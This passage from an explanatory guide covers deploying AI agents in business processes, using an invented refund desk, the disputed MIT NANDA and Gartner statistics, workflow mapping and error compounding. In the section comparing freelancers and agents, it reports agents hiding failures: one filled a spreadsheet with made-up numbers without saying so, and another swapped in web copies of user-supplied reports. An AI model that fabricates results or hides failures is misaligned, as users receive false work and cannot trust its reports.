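T, H, R and C are scores from 0 to 1 for technical performance, human factors, stability over time, and fit with the organisation's rules and business aims. Their weights add up to 1, and for high-stakes uses the paper suggests 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25 respectively. In its example, a system with 0.9 for technical performance but only 0.2 for both human factors and stability gets 0.55 overall, which implies a score of about 0.76 for fit with the organisation's rules and aims.

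The formula penalises an agent that is good only at benchmarks, but it lets a high score on one item make up for a disastrous score on another. With the suggested weights, a refund agent that broke consumer law, and so got zero on the last item, would still score 0.75 if it earned full marks on the first three. A shop would do better to look at the four scores separately and set a minimum for each.

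### The claim that 95% of organisations get no return

In the summer of 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' AI projects were failing. This figure, the best-known one on AI's economic results, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA, a group at MIT that develops technology for connecting AI agents. The report covers generative AI in general, including chatbots, and not only agents.

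Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They labelled the findings preliminary. None of the samples was random, and the report doesn't show how they derived the 95% figure from this evidence.

The closest the MIT NANDA report comes to deriving its failure rate is a chart of AI tools built for a particular task, which shows 20% of organisations reaching a pilot and 5% successfully implementing a tool. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) points out that the report does not explain what the 5% is a percentage of. The failure rate among organisations that ran pilots is 75% if both figures are shares of all organisations (5 of every 20 succeeded), and 95% if the 5% is a share of those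 that ran pilots. The same chart puts successful implementation of general-purpose tools at 40%.

The definition of "successful" is also demanding. Raynovich quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton business school professor, who found that a tool had to cause "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact" (P&L is profit and loss) to qualify. By this definition, an agent that saved the invented refund desk five of its 100 hours a week might well count as unsuccessful, although its return would not be zero. Werbach called on NANDA to release its full data or retract the report.

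According to *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, by the venture capital firm Wing, the survey asked how many pilots organisations had launched since January 2024 and how many were now deployed at scale. The answers could give a deployment rate but not a financial return. Wing also finds the same number used for three different claims: that 5% of custom tools reach production, that 95% of organisations get zero return, and that 5% of integrated pilots extract millions in value. These claims are not equivalent, because a tool could easily reach production without earning millions.

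The critics also have commercial interests. Wing invests in technology companies, and Raynovich's firm sells access to a database of AI case studies. Raynovich cites more than 130 of them as evidence that companies do benefit, but admits that the collection favours successes. A list of successes cannot refute a high failure rate, because even a 5% success rate would produce that many successes across a very large number of projects. The criticism of NANDA's arithmetic is much stronger, because it depends only on the report.

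A Fortune headline changed the number again, to 95% of pilots failing, and later writers took the figure from Fortune. Basu, who leads an AI engineering group at Oracle Cloud, lists the MIT study "as reported in Fortune" among the references for an article.

NANDA does not seem to have published a revised figure. Other organisations have since run their own surveys, but the results are hard to compare. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, compares the 95% with a Wharton report from October 2025 in which 75% of enterprises already had a positive return. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that 31% of the AI uses it studied were in full production, double the share in 2024. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of more than 3,200 business and technology leaders, 25% said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments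 into production.

ISG and Deloitte measured whether projects were in use, not whether they paid for themselves, so their figures do not disprove the 95% claim. They do count against the popular version, in which nearly every pilot is abandoned. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) supports a more modest claim than that 95% of organisations have gained nothing. It describes a majority as still trying to get from individual productivity to financial impact.

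### The forecast that 40% of agent projects will be cancelled

The other much-quoted number is a prediction about agents. In a June 2025 press release, the business research firm Gartner (2025) forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls.

The press release does not explain how Gartner arrived at 40%. It includes a poll in which Gartner asked 3,412 attendees at a January 2025 webinar about their organisations' investment in agentic AI. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly, 42% conservatively and 8% not at all, while 31% were waiting or unsure. The poll makes the forecast look better supported than it is, because the answers do not show how many projects respondents had cancelled or expected to cancel.

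Gartner analyst Anushree Verma gave three reasons: most projects were early experiments driven by hype, many did not need an agent, and models were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals by themselves. The last reason has weakened considerably, since the best models can now complete far longer tasks. Better models do less to solve the first two problems. A company still wastes money if it uses even a very capable agent where a simple program would do.

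A cancelled project is also not always a failure. If the invented shop built a prototype in a week, found that its clerks rely on unwritten rules, and stopped to write them down, it would have cancelled a project but learned something useful at little cost. Gartner's 40% would also leave out a company that kept paying for a poor agent because nobody had measured its errors.

Writers nevertheless treat the forecast as a finding. Pan and colleagues, for example, cite a Reuters report about it to support the statement that agent deployments "often fail or underdeliver", although a prediction about 2027 is not evidence of what was already happening in 2025.

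Gartner does not appear to have revised the forecast, but in May 2026 it published a separate one that is easy to confuse with it. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents in production. This figure is a share of enterprises, whereas the earlier one is a share of projects. If 100 companies each ran ten agents and 40 companies each withdrew one, 40% of the companies would be affected but only 4% of the agents.

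The original forecast has about 13 months left to run. Checking it will require counting how many projects companies started and how many they cancelled, but the press release defines neither a project nor a cancellation.

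## Mapping the work as it is actually done

VentureBeat's respondents complained most often that their tests matched real-world outcomes poorly. A team can write realistic tests only if it knows what the work involves, and official documents rarely describe the work in enough detail. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), who have built agents for several organisations, write in *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* that staff depend on informal rules and judgment that few companies document. They write that agents built without this knowledge work in ideal cases but break down in real ones.

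To map a workflow, a team chooses one process and its end result, watches people do the work, reads past cases and system logs, asks staff about exceptions, and draws the steps. No single source is enough, because documents leave out habits, system logs record only part of the work, and people forget to mention what they do automatically.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures, distinguish work as imagined from work as done. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) defines the first as the assumptions people hold about how they or others should do a job, and the second as how someone actually does it. The distinction goes back to French ergonomics in the 1950s.

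Written procedures differ from the actual work partly because every procedure assumes certain conditions, such as a correct delivery record. The people who write procedures also tend to do so away from the workplace and without up-to-date knowledge of it. A manager who writes bad instructions for other people may never find out, whereas a clerk who plans their own day badly finds out within hours.

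Ashraf, Jei and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Analysis Technique*, compared a 16-step procedure with filmed work in a simulator of an offshore oil platform. Workers wore hard-hat cameras while they drained and refilled a column beside a tank, a routine job that keeps the tank's level readings accurate. One worker did the job successfully and without incident, but closed two valves in the opposite order from the procedure, opened a vent quickly instead of slowly, and was never filmed emptying the drained fluid into the proper tank.

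Some of these departures matter more than others. Closing the valves in a different order probably made no difference, because the worker shut both before draining began. Opening a vent quickly could be dangerous even if nothing went wrong that day. To judge such cases, Ashraf and colleagues link each step to the goal it serves, and that goal to the purpose of the whole system.

Written procedures can differ greatly from the work as it is actually done. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* compares the two for giving drugs by infusion at a veterinary hospital. The written procedures contain seven tasks, while a model of the actual work has 43 functions. Part of the difference comes from the method, which also counts background functions, so staff do not necessarily do six times as much as the documents describe.

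Staff often have good reasons for a shortcut. *Guideline developers are not the only experts* discusses primary care doctors who do not take a full set of vital signs from every patient, because they can usually tell who is safe to send home. If a rule made them measure everyone, some patients without sepsis would have an abnormal reading, and the sepsis protocol would then call for further investigation. An agent that followed every written step could create similar extra work.

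A procedure can also be impractical. Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015), in *Where the rubber meets the road*, note that a clinical guideline can be difficult or impossible to follow when it doesn't match daily work. Hollnagel nevertheless advises against simply rewriting the procedure to match whatever staff do, and it is more useful to ask why they do it.

### Choosing a process and watching it

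"Customer service" is too broad to map. The hypothetical refund desk could instead map how it handles a refund request. That process starts when the request arrives and ends when the customer has either the money or a reason for the refusal, and the accounts team's software has accepted the entry. Without that last condition, the map would miss the reason code that the accounts team needs.

A process often crosses departments. *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990), an influential article by a management consultant, describes how Ford tried to improve accounts payable and found it futile to change that department alone, because the work also depended on purchasing and on the staff who received the goods.

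An observer then sits with several clerks, new and experienced, on busy and quiet days. The observer notes each system a clerk opens, each question to a colleague, and each departure from the written procedure, and soon afterwards asks the clerk why. People tend to follow rules more carefully when someone is watching, so it helps to explain that the aim is to learn from shortcuts, not to punish them, and to compare what the observer saw with past cases.

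### Past cases and unwritten rules

Suppose the invented desk draws 200 past requests at random. Two experienced clerks read each one separately, without seeing the original decision. If the written policy gives a clear answer, they count the case as settled. If it does not, but both clerks reach the same decision for the same reason, they have found an unwritten rule. The remaining cases follow no rule that anyone can state.

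| What settles the case | Cases in the sample | Share | Expected requests per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written policy | 156 | 78% | 780 |
| An unwritten rule | 34 | 17% | 170 |
| No rule | 10 | 5% | 50 |

At six minutes per case, the two clerks would need 40 hours, less than half the time the desk spends on refunds in a week. They would learn that the written policy does not settle about 220 requests a week. An agent with only that policy would have to guess at those requests or hand them to someone.

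Suppose 14 of the 34 cases that follow unwritten rules involve the courier that marks lost parcels as delivered. Others involve gift sets, or customers who returned an item late because the shop sent the wrong label. The team writes each rule down and asks the manager to approve or reject it, because a habit that every clerk shares can still be unfair or unlawful.

The manager has to make a rule for the ten cases that lack one, or name the person who will decide them. Past decisions are no guide, since one clerk might have paid where another refused. Once the shop has settled the right answers, these cases can also serve as tests.

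Even 200 cases will miss rare problems. If one request in 1,000 involves a customer who has died, the desk sees about one a week, but a random sample of 200 has about an 82% chance (0.999^200) of containing none. Clerks remember unusual cases, so interviews can help find them.

General questions tend to produce the official answer. An interviewer learns more by asking a clerk which request last needed a colleague's help, or which requests the clerk would keep away from a new starter. The interviewer can then look up the case and check what happened, since a vivid story may describe something that happened years ago or only once.

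### What system logs show and miss

Process mining uses the records in an organisation's software to reconstruct how work flows through it. It starts with an event log, in which each entry gives the case, the activity, the time and often who did it. At the invented desk, an entry might record that a clerk found the order for request 1047 at 10:02.

*Efficient Construction of Behavior Graphs for Uncertain Event Data* (2020) explains two main ways software can use the log. Process discovery builds a model of the workflow from the recorded sequences. Conformance checking compares those sequences with an official model and measures the differences. If the official order is verify, check, pay, and the log shows one request went through check, pay, verify, the software flags that request.

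Process mining can cover every request the system recorded, while an observer might see 50. It shows how often requests go back to an earlier step, which route most of them take, and how long they wait between steps. It can also reveal patterns that a clerk who handles one request at a time may not notice, such as customers writing three times before anyone replies.

Business software usually generates several separate logs, and *Extended Event Log* (2024) describes extracting suitable data from them as difficult and time-consuming. Email archives can add events that the main system lacks. *Mining Uncertain Event Data in Process Mining* (2019) traces missing or altered events to software faults and data entry mistakes, and also notes that staff record some work partly or wholly on paper.

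An event missing from a log may have been skipped, or it may have happened without being recorded. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) gives an example in which the first logged activity cannot be the first activity in the official process. If staff followed the process, the system must have failed to log the earlier step. But someone mapping the real work wants to know whether staff skipped that step, and assuming they followed the process rules that out in advance. If the invented desk's log has no identity check for one request, the clerk may have forgotten it or done it by phone. Even a logged check may mean only that the clerk ticked a box to reach the next screen.

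Logs also rarely contain the reasons for decisions. They could show that clerks pay most customers who report a missing parcel from one courier, but someone still has to ask why.

### Drawing the steps

Hierarchical task analysis is a long-established way to organise what the team has found. *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a short guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), sets out the method. After defining the task and collecting data, the analyst puts the overall goal at the top and divides it into smaller and smaller subgoals until each branch ends in something a person does. The analyst then adds plans, which state the order of the steps and the conditions for doing them.

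Part of the invented desk's hierarchy might look like this:

- Resolve the refund request.
  - Check that the order is eligible.
    - Compare the purchase date with the return period.
    - Look up the delivery record.
    - Look up which courier carried the parcel.

The plan for the eligibility check could include the previously unwritten rule about the courier as its last step: "Compare the dates. If the customer says nothing came, look up the delivery record. If it shows a delivery, look up the courier."

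The hierarchy can grow quickly. In *Protocols versus practice* (2024), researchers turned eight written procedures for checking prescriptions in English community pharmacies into six main subtasks and 28 smaller ones before comparing them with practice.

The analyst therefore needs a rule for when to stop. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett continues until the analysis reveals the source of a performance problem and suggests a solution. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the probability of a mistake at a step by the cost of the mistake, and to stop dividing the step when the result is small enough. Suppose clerks at the invented desk misspell a customer's name once in 1,000 requests, at a cost of 2 each time. The expected cost is 0.002 per request, or 2 a week. If they misjudge eligibility once in 50 requests, at a cost of 40 each time, the expected cost is 0.80 per request, or 800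 a week, so the eligibility step deserves a closer look.

Hierarchical task analysis shows what the work consists of and where decisions occur. Ashraf and colleagues note that it may not fully account for unanticipated events. AHRQ adds that it can take a lot of time on large tasks and usually does not point directly to a design. The method still provides material for a design. In *Hierarchical task analysis*, Stanton (2006) includes predicting errors and dividing work between people and machines among its uses.

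A team building an agent needs more than a diagram of steps. In Annett's account, each operation has a goal, an input that starts it, an action, and feedback that ends it. The team also has to know who has authority and what happens after a mistake. The table records one step at the invented desk, paying the refund.

| What to record | Entry for "pay the refund" |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A clerk has set the amount |
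| Inputs | Order number, amount, original payment method |
| Decision rule | Pay the original card; if it has expired, offer a bank transfer |
| Who may decide | Any clerk up to 100, a supervisor above that |
| Systems touched | Reads the order database, writes to the payment system |
| Cost of an error | The sum overpaid, or a customer left without money |
| Whether someone can undo it | Rarely, once the money has reached the customer |
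| How soon an error shows | Within days if the customer gets too little; perhaps never if the customer gets too much |

The last three entries show how steps that look equally simple can differ. A clerk can correct a misspelled name at any time, but an overpayment may go unnoticed and be impossible to recover.

### Comparing people and agents step by step

Researchers have begun to make such maps from screen recordings. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 qualified freelancers, three per task, with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The freelancers could use any software, including AI. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. The study did not include any current model.

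A recording tool captured each person's mouse and keyboard actions and took a screenshot at each one. After the researchers merged repeated actions, such as consecutive key presses, the average recording of a person's work still had 981 actions. Software then split the recording wherever the screen changed sharply, for example when someone moved from a browser to a spreadsheet. A language model joined neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose, so that widening columns and adding borders became one step, formatting the sheet. It described the small steps first and combined them into larger ones, up to the whole task.

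The researchers used a language model to check these maps, and a selection of its judgments agreed substantially with their own. But the method was weaker when an agent hid a failure. In one example, an agent made up five entries, but the map repeated its instruction and said it had extracted data from five receipts.

At the top level, people and agents shared 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order. But in the details, people used visual tools such as Excel and PowerPoint, while agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even design. A map of only the top-level steps would have hidden most of this difference.

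On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39. The agents' costs are per attempt and leave out the time a person would spend checking the work.

The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. Some agents hid their difficulties. One could not read scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible made-up numbers without saying so. Another had trouble reading company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. This might be harmless with public reports, but a shop's private order records have no substitute online.

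Wang and colleagues also compared freelancers who chose to use AI with those who worked without it. Those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3% faster. Those who had it do the whole task worked 17.7% slower, largely because they spent time checking and correcting the result. This comparison is based on only about 12 recordings that involved AI, roughly a quarter of the human recordings, and in about three of those the person automated the whole task. The freelancers also chose their own approach, and the researchers suggest that those who automated everything may have had less expertise.

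Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these success rates and costs are a poor guide to current models. The study also gave people and agents the same written instructions for jobs outside the people's own workplaces. Neither group could ask a colleague or draw on experience, such as knowing which courier is unreliable, so the 83% overlap may be higher than a company would find in its own work.

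In one small demonstration, a map of how a person did the work gave an agent a method it lacked, but could not make up for a missing ability. When the researchers gave the agent a map of how a person had handled the scanned bills, it copied the procedure, read the bills one by one, and completed the task correctly. On another task, the agent could not find its way through the files, and a map did not help. A person collected the files first, and the agent then finished the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

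### The risk of drafting the map from documents

A team in a hurry might give a model the company's procedures and ask it to draw the workflow. The result would leave out whatever the documents leave out. It might also contradict the documents, because the model was trained on descriptions of thousands of ordinary refund desks and may draw a typical one instead of the company's own.

In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten models and four business processes, including sales orders and complaints. They reversed the order of each process in one version and shuffled its activities in another. In the reversed sales process, the company confirms the order first and receives the customer's inquiry last. The models had to draw each process from a text description or from a summary of an event log. The researchers measured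 whether each drawing was closer to the version the model had received or to the normal process.

Ten models each attempted two altered versions of four processes, making 80 attempts for each kind of input. With the ordinary prompt, the models clearly reverted to the normal process in 27 attempts from text and 20 from logs. When the prompt told them to ignore their background knowledge and rely only on the input, these figures fell to 13 and 10.

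Skill at drawing normal processes did little to prevent errors on altered ones. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on unaltered descriptions, averaging a similarity of 0.80 out of 1, but its average fell to 0.33 on reversed descriptions and 0.11 on shuffled ones.

Newer models may do better. A model could also reasonably suspect a mistake in a description of a company that confirms orders before anyone has asked to buy something, since no real company does this. A real company's peculiarities are less obvious, so a model may be more likely to replace them with common practice. At the invented desk, a model might well write that clerks refuse a claim when the courier's record shows a delivery. That rule is sensible and common in other shops, but these clerks do the opposite.

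Models can still save time by transcribing interviews, grouping similar cases and suggesting a first draft of the workflow map. The team can ask for a past case or an observation to support each step, treat any step without one as a guess, and have a clerk check every step.

### Trying the map on a newcomer

A map is good enough to build from when a newcomer can use it to decide cases as the experts did. To test this, the team keeps some past cases out of the analysis before drawing the map. Experienced staff decide these cases independently. Someone from another department then uses the map to work through the same case files without seeing the staff's decisions. Where the map gives no rule, the right answer is to pass the case to whoever has authority to decide it.

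High overall agreement can hide failures on exceptions. Suppose the invented desk sets aside 50 cases in addition to its 200. If they resemble the first sample, the written policy settles 39 of them and 11 are exceptions. A newcomer who matched the experts on all 39 but on only six of the exceptions would score 90%, even though the map had failed on the other five. The desk should score exceptions separately, and may want to add more of them.

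For each disagreement, the newcomer points to the line of the map that led to the decision. If there is no such line, the map has a gap. If the newcomer misunderstood the line, its wording needs work. Sometimes the newcomer will be right and the experts wrong. The newcomer should also mark every guess, because a person can fill a gap with common sense without anyone noticing, and an agent may fill the same gap differently.

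A map that passes this test captures how the experts decide, but they may still decide badly. Hollnagel calls work as done a moving target, so the desk would have to repeat the test after a change of courier, policy or software.

### Finding the slowest step

Even after mapping the work, a team will gain little by starting with the step that an agent can do most easily if the work then waits at a slower step.

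In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how AI tools affected software developers' output, using data on more than 100,000 developers. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Tools that complete code as a developer types raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of finished releases by 30%.

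In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article from MIT's business school, Eastwood reports that the researchers attribute the difference to human work that had not changed, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. Eastwood adds that they did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software. A fairer comparison may therefore be 140% against 30%, which is still a large gap.

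The researchers' model explains why faster coding has a limited effect. It combines the output of one stage, X, with human effort at the next, H. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for a reviewer's time. If both inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here only for illustration, the output of the second stage is

Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

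When X and H are both 1, Y is 1. Doubling X raises Y to about 1.21. Even an unlimited supply of code raises Y to only about 1.26, because the reviewers have no more time than before.

The study was observational, and part of the gap may come from developers committing smaller or less valuable changes more often. Demirer and colleagues caution that software development may not be typical of other work. They also found that total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces they examined, so the extra code had not obviously reached more users.

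Which step is slowest depends on whether the organisation wants to shorten customers' waits or save staff time. Suppose a customer of the invented shop waits four days for a refund, three of them while the warehouse confirms that the item has come back. The clerk's six minutes are about 0.1% of that wait. An agent that did the clerk's work instantly could save up to 100 hours of staff time a week, but customers would hardly notice. The shop should start with the warehouse if it wants faster refunds, and time the seven steps if it wants to save staff time. If the eligibility check takes three of the six minutes, an agent that did everything else could save at most 50 hours a week.

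### The objection that mapping preserves a bad process

Hammer's article, subtitled "Don't Automate, Obliterate", argues that companies waste money when they use computers to speed up procedures that no longer make sense. Hammer calls this "paving the cow paths". By this reasoning, a careful map of the refund desk could lead the shop to build an expensive agent that reproduces every bad habit.

Ford is Hammer's main example. More than 500 people worked in its North American accounts payable department in the early 1980s, and managers hoped that new computers would cut that number by 20%. Then they learned that Mazda, a smaller company, used five people. Ford's clerks spent most of their time on cases in which the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice disagreed. Ford stopped using invoices and paid when the goods arrived, instead of helping the clerks investigate faster. Where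 it introduced the new process, it needed 75% fewer people.

But Ford's managers began by analysing the existing system. Otherwise, they might not have known that mismatches took up most of the clerks' time. They also had to recognise an unwritten rule, that Ford paid when it received the invoice, before they could replace it. Hammer says that a team must study the existing process until it understands what the process is trying to accomplish. At one insurance company, nobody in the regional offices knew that the head office filed the reports they regularly sent and never used them.

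Hammer's objection therefore applies to a map that records only what happens. A team can meet it by asking why each step exists and what would go wrong without it, then removing pointless steps before building anything. Bandara and colleagues warn similarly that teams used to conventional software try to specify an agent's behaviour exhaustively and end up with something slow to change and easy to break. The map needs to specify what the agent must achieve and where its authority ends, but not every click.

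Redesigning a process from scratch is also risky. Hammer describes redesign as an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result, and *The Users Guide to Reengineering*, from the consulting firm Bain, reports his estimate that 70% of such efforts fail. This is one expert's estimate, not a count, but it gives a company little reason to discard a process it doesn't yet understand.

At the invented desk, the 14 cases involving one courier make up 7% of the sample, or about 70 requests a week. The shop could set up an agent to accept those customers' claims. It could also prevent most of those requests by requiring the courier to photograph each delivery, or by hiring a different courier.

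## Dividing the steps between code, models, agents and people

Once the invented shop has mapped its refund desk and removed the steps it doesn't need, someone has to decide what will carry out each remaining step. Bandara and colleagues argue that decisions like this now hold projects up more than programming does, because AI tools can write so much of the code. There are four choices for each step:

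- Ordinary code applies rules that programmers have written, such as a comparison of two dates.
- A single model call gives a language model some text and gets back one answer. It could turn a customer's email into an order number, an item and a reason for the return.
- An agent gets a goal and some tools and chooses its own path. It might search for an order by name, then by postcode, and then ask the customer.
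- A person does the step, perhaps with information that software has collected.

### Choosing what carries out a step

The choice of code, a model, an agent or a person for each step depends on whether staff can write down the rule, how much the input varies, whether someone can easily check the result, whether the business can undo it, and who is accountable for it.

Code suits steps that apply an exact rule to predictable input. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) separates work that is correct only if software executes it exactly as specified, such as repeating a step for every item on a list, from work with no single correct output, such as summarising a text. Many steps involve both. The return period is an exact rule, but customers describe dates differently, so a model could extract the date and code could check it against the rule. It would be better for code to take the purchase date from the order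 record, because a model could misread an ambiguous date such as 3/4, which can be in March or April.

The effort of writing code used to be a reason not to use it for small steps. A model can now do much of the writing, though somebody still has to know the rule the code should follow. *Compiled AI* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes short pieces of business logic once. The system tests them and then runs them as ordinary code, so no model makes the decisions on live cases.

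If the input varies but the step has one clear output, a single model call is usually enough. An agent makes sense when nobody can specify the path in advance. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word, and agents use more of them. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) reports 10,000 to 50,000 tokens for work that agents direct, 1,000 to 5,000 for fixed steps with a few model calls, and none for pure code. It recommends letting agents explore first, then turning the paths that prove reliable into code. A person should confirm that each path is right before it becomes code, because an agent can repeat the same mistake many times.

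An unreliable step can be acceptable if its output is easy to check. If a model misreads an order number, code can immediately look up whether that order exists and belongs to the customer. A wrong refusal is much harder to catch, because somebody has to reread the complaint. Steps that nobody can undo, such as most payments, need to be either performed very reliably or checked beforehand.

Some decisions also need a person who can answer for them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists subjectivity, the extent to which success depends on preference rather than fact, as a characteristic of tasks. Whether to refund a loyal customer who missed the deadline by a day is partly a matter of preference, and the shop's manager may want to take responsibility for the decision. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged how much work an AI should do separately from who should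 make the important decisions. An agent could therefore collect the order history, photographs and similar past cases, and leave the decision to a supervisor. The 50 or so requests a week that follow no rule would take a person about five hours.

The desk might divide its seven steps like this:

| Step | Performer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Single model call | Customers write in their own words |
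| Find the order | Code | An order number leads to one record |
| Verify the customer | Code | The rule is exact and nobody may skip it |
| Check that the order is eligible | Single model call, or a person if no rule applies | Complaints vary, and a few need judgment |
| Set the amount | Code | It is arithmetic on recorded prices |
| Pay the refund | Code | A mistake is hard to undo |
| Notify the customer | Single model call | The wording varies, and code can check the amount |

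The table assigns no step to an agent. An agent could still be useful for finding the order when a customer gives no order number, and it would need permission only to read orders. A project that began as "build a refund agent" may turn out to need mostly ordinary software.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 templates that users had shared for n8n, a platform for connecting applications with little programming. The most common arrangement had a logic step, such as a filter or a condition, on each side of the model, and it accounted for 27% of the places where a model appeared. The researchers could trace error handling to a model's output in only 684 templates, about 11%. The templates are shared designs rather than measured deployments, so they don't show how well the workflows perform.

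### Leaving a step as it is

A team can also decide not to automate a step. The shop's one request a week that involves a customer who has died takes six minutes, or about five hours of staff time a year. If a developer spent two days building and testing software for these requests, the shop would need about three years to recover the time, even if the software never failed and nobody had to maintain it. A grieving relative may also prefer to deal with a person.

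Capability alone is a poor reason to automate a step. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) rates tasks by what agents can do with them, on a four-level scale. At the first level, an agent has no meaningful role. At the second, an AI assists a person at each step, and at the third it does large parts of the work while a person performs or reviews the rest. The fourth is full delegation, in which a person only assigns the task and accepts the result. A company may have good reasons to choose a lower level than an agent can handle, for instance when reviewing the result takes almost as long as producing it.

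People may also learn from work that looks routine. The clerks at the invented desk discovered the unreliable courier by reading complaints, and if nobody reads any, the next such problem may take longer to find. So the shop could have clerks keep handling a small share of ordinary requests.

### How errors add up across steps

Suppose a model performs all seven steps at the invented desk and gets each one right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and nothing catches them, as in the earlier example at 99%, all seven steps go right for 86.8% of requests (0.98^7), so about 132 of the week's 1,000 requests go wrong.

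Now suppose that code takes over the four steps marked in the table and gets each right 99.9% of the time. It still fails occasionally, because programs contain bugs and order records contain mistakes. The result is

0.999^4 × 0.98^3 = 0.937

or 93.7%, which leaves about 63 wrong requests a week. Nearly all of these come from the three steps that the model still performs. With perfect code there would still be 59, so further work on the code would achieve little.

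If errors at different steps are not independent, the same 2% error rate at every step can produce from 20 to 140 wrong requests. The total is 140 if no two errors fall on the same request, and 20 if all seven steps fail on the same 20 requests, perhaps because those customers wrote confusing emails. In the second case, moving four steps into code would not reduce the total, since the other three would still fail on the same 20. The shop should therefore find out which requests go wrong before it decides which steps to change.

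Multiplying the step figures is also sound only if each figure is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. If a team measures the eligibility step on live cases, the figure will mix the step's own mistakes with those caused by receiving the wrong order. The team can avoid most of this by testing the step on past cases with correct inputs.

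Models also tend to do worse after a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites results from a coding agent running GPT-4, an old model. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks could explain part of that difference. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that between 20% and 48% of agent failures on three benchmarks resembled this pattern of earlier mistakes leading to more. At the refund desk, a second mistake on the same request would not increase the number of wrong requests, but it could make that request harder to correct.

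The calculation so far does not include any error correction. A check that caught and corrected half of the 132 wrong requests would leave 66, about the same result as moving four steps into code. Correction matters even more on longer tasks. Wang, Wen and colleagues model a run in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ruining the run. If the agent never corrects an error, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step, about 60% do.

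However, agents often miss the chance. The same researchers studied 95 failed runs by several multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Because all the runs had failed, they cannot show how often agents recover. Claude labelled the runs. In 59% of the 88 runs the researchers compared, the step where Claude placed the origin of the error was at most one step from the one people had marked as the decisive mistake. The researchers have not yet had people check a sample of Claude's other labels.

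Another way to catch errors is to repeat a step and take the majority answer. If three independent attempts are each right 98% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time (3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³). Seven such steps would leave about eight wrong requests a week. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided a disk-moving puzzle into tiny steps and used voting, and the error rate per step remained stable as the puzzle grew. But in that puzzle, the current position of the disks determines the correct move. Three attempts to interpret the same ambiguous email will probably produce the same mistake, so voting would reduce the refund desk's errors by less than calculated here.

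### Who controls the sequence

After deciding who or what performs each step, a team still has to decide who or what chooses the next one. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) treats these as separate decisions. A person, a rule-based program or an AI agent can perform a step, and any of them can also control the whole process, which the paper calls orchestration.

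Under human orchestration, a person decides what happens next but may delegate parts of the work. For example, a detective running an investigation uses a database to find criminal records and an agent to look for patterns in digital evidence. Under rule-based orchestration, software follows a sequence that its designers set in advance, as with robots that weld and paint cars. Under agentic orchestration, an agent receives a high-level goal and manages the whole process, such as negotiating with suppliers with the authority to close the deal.

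One component can therefore perform a step while another controls the sequence. At the invented desk, code could run the seven steps in order, call a model for three of them, and start an agent only to search for a missing order. When that agent finished, control would return to the code. Alternatively, an agent could control the sequence and use ordinary code to calculate the amount. Only in this second design could the agent decide to pay before verifying the customer.

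Dumas and colleagues also describe several ways to share work within a process. In triage, software sends simple cases to an agent, standard ones to a rule-based program and sensitive ones to a person. An agent can also do the main work for a person to approve, or check a person's work for mistakes. They propose these arrangements as a vision and have not tested them in the paper, but the categories help a team specify how much freedom it gives an agent.

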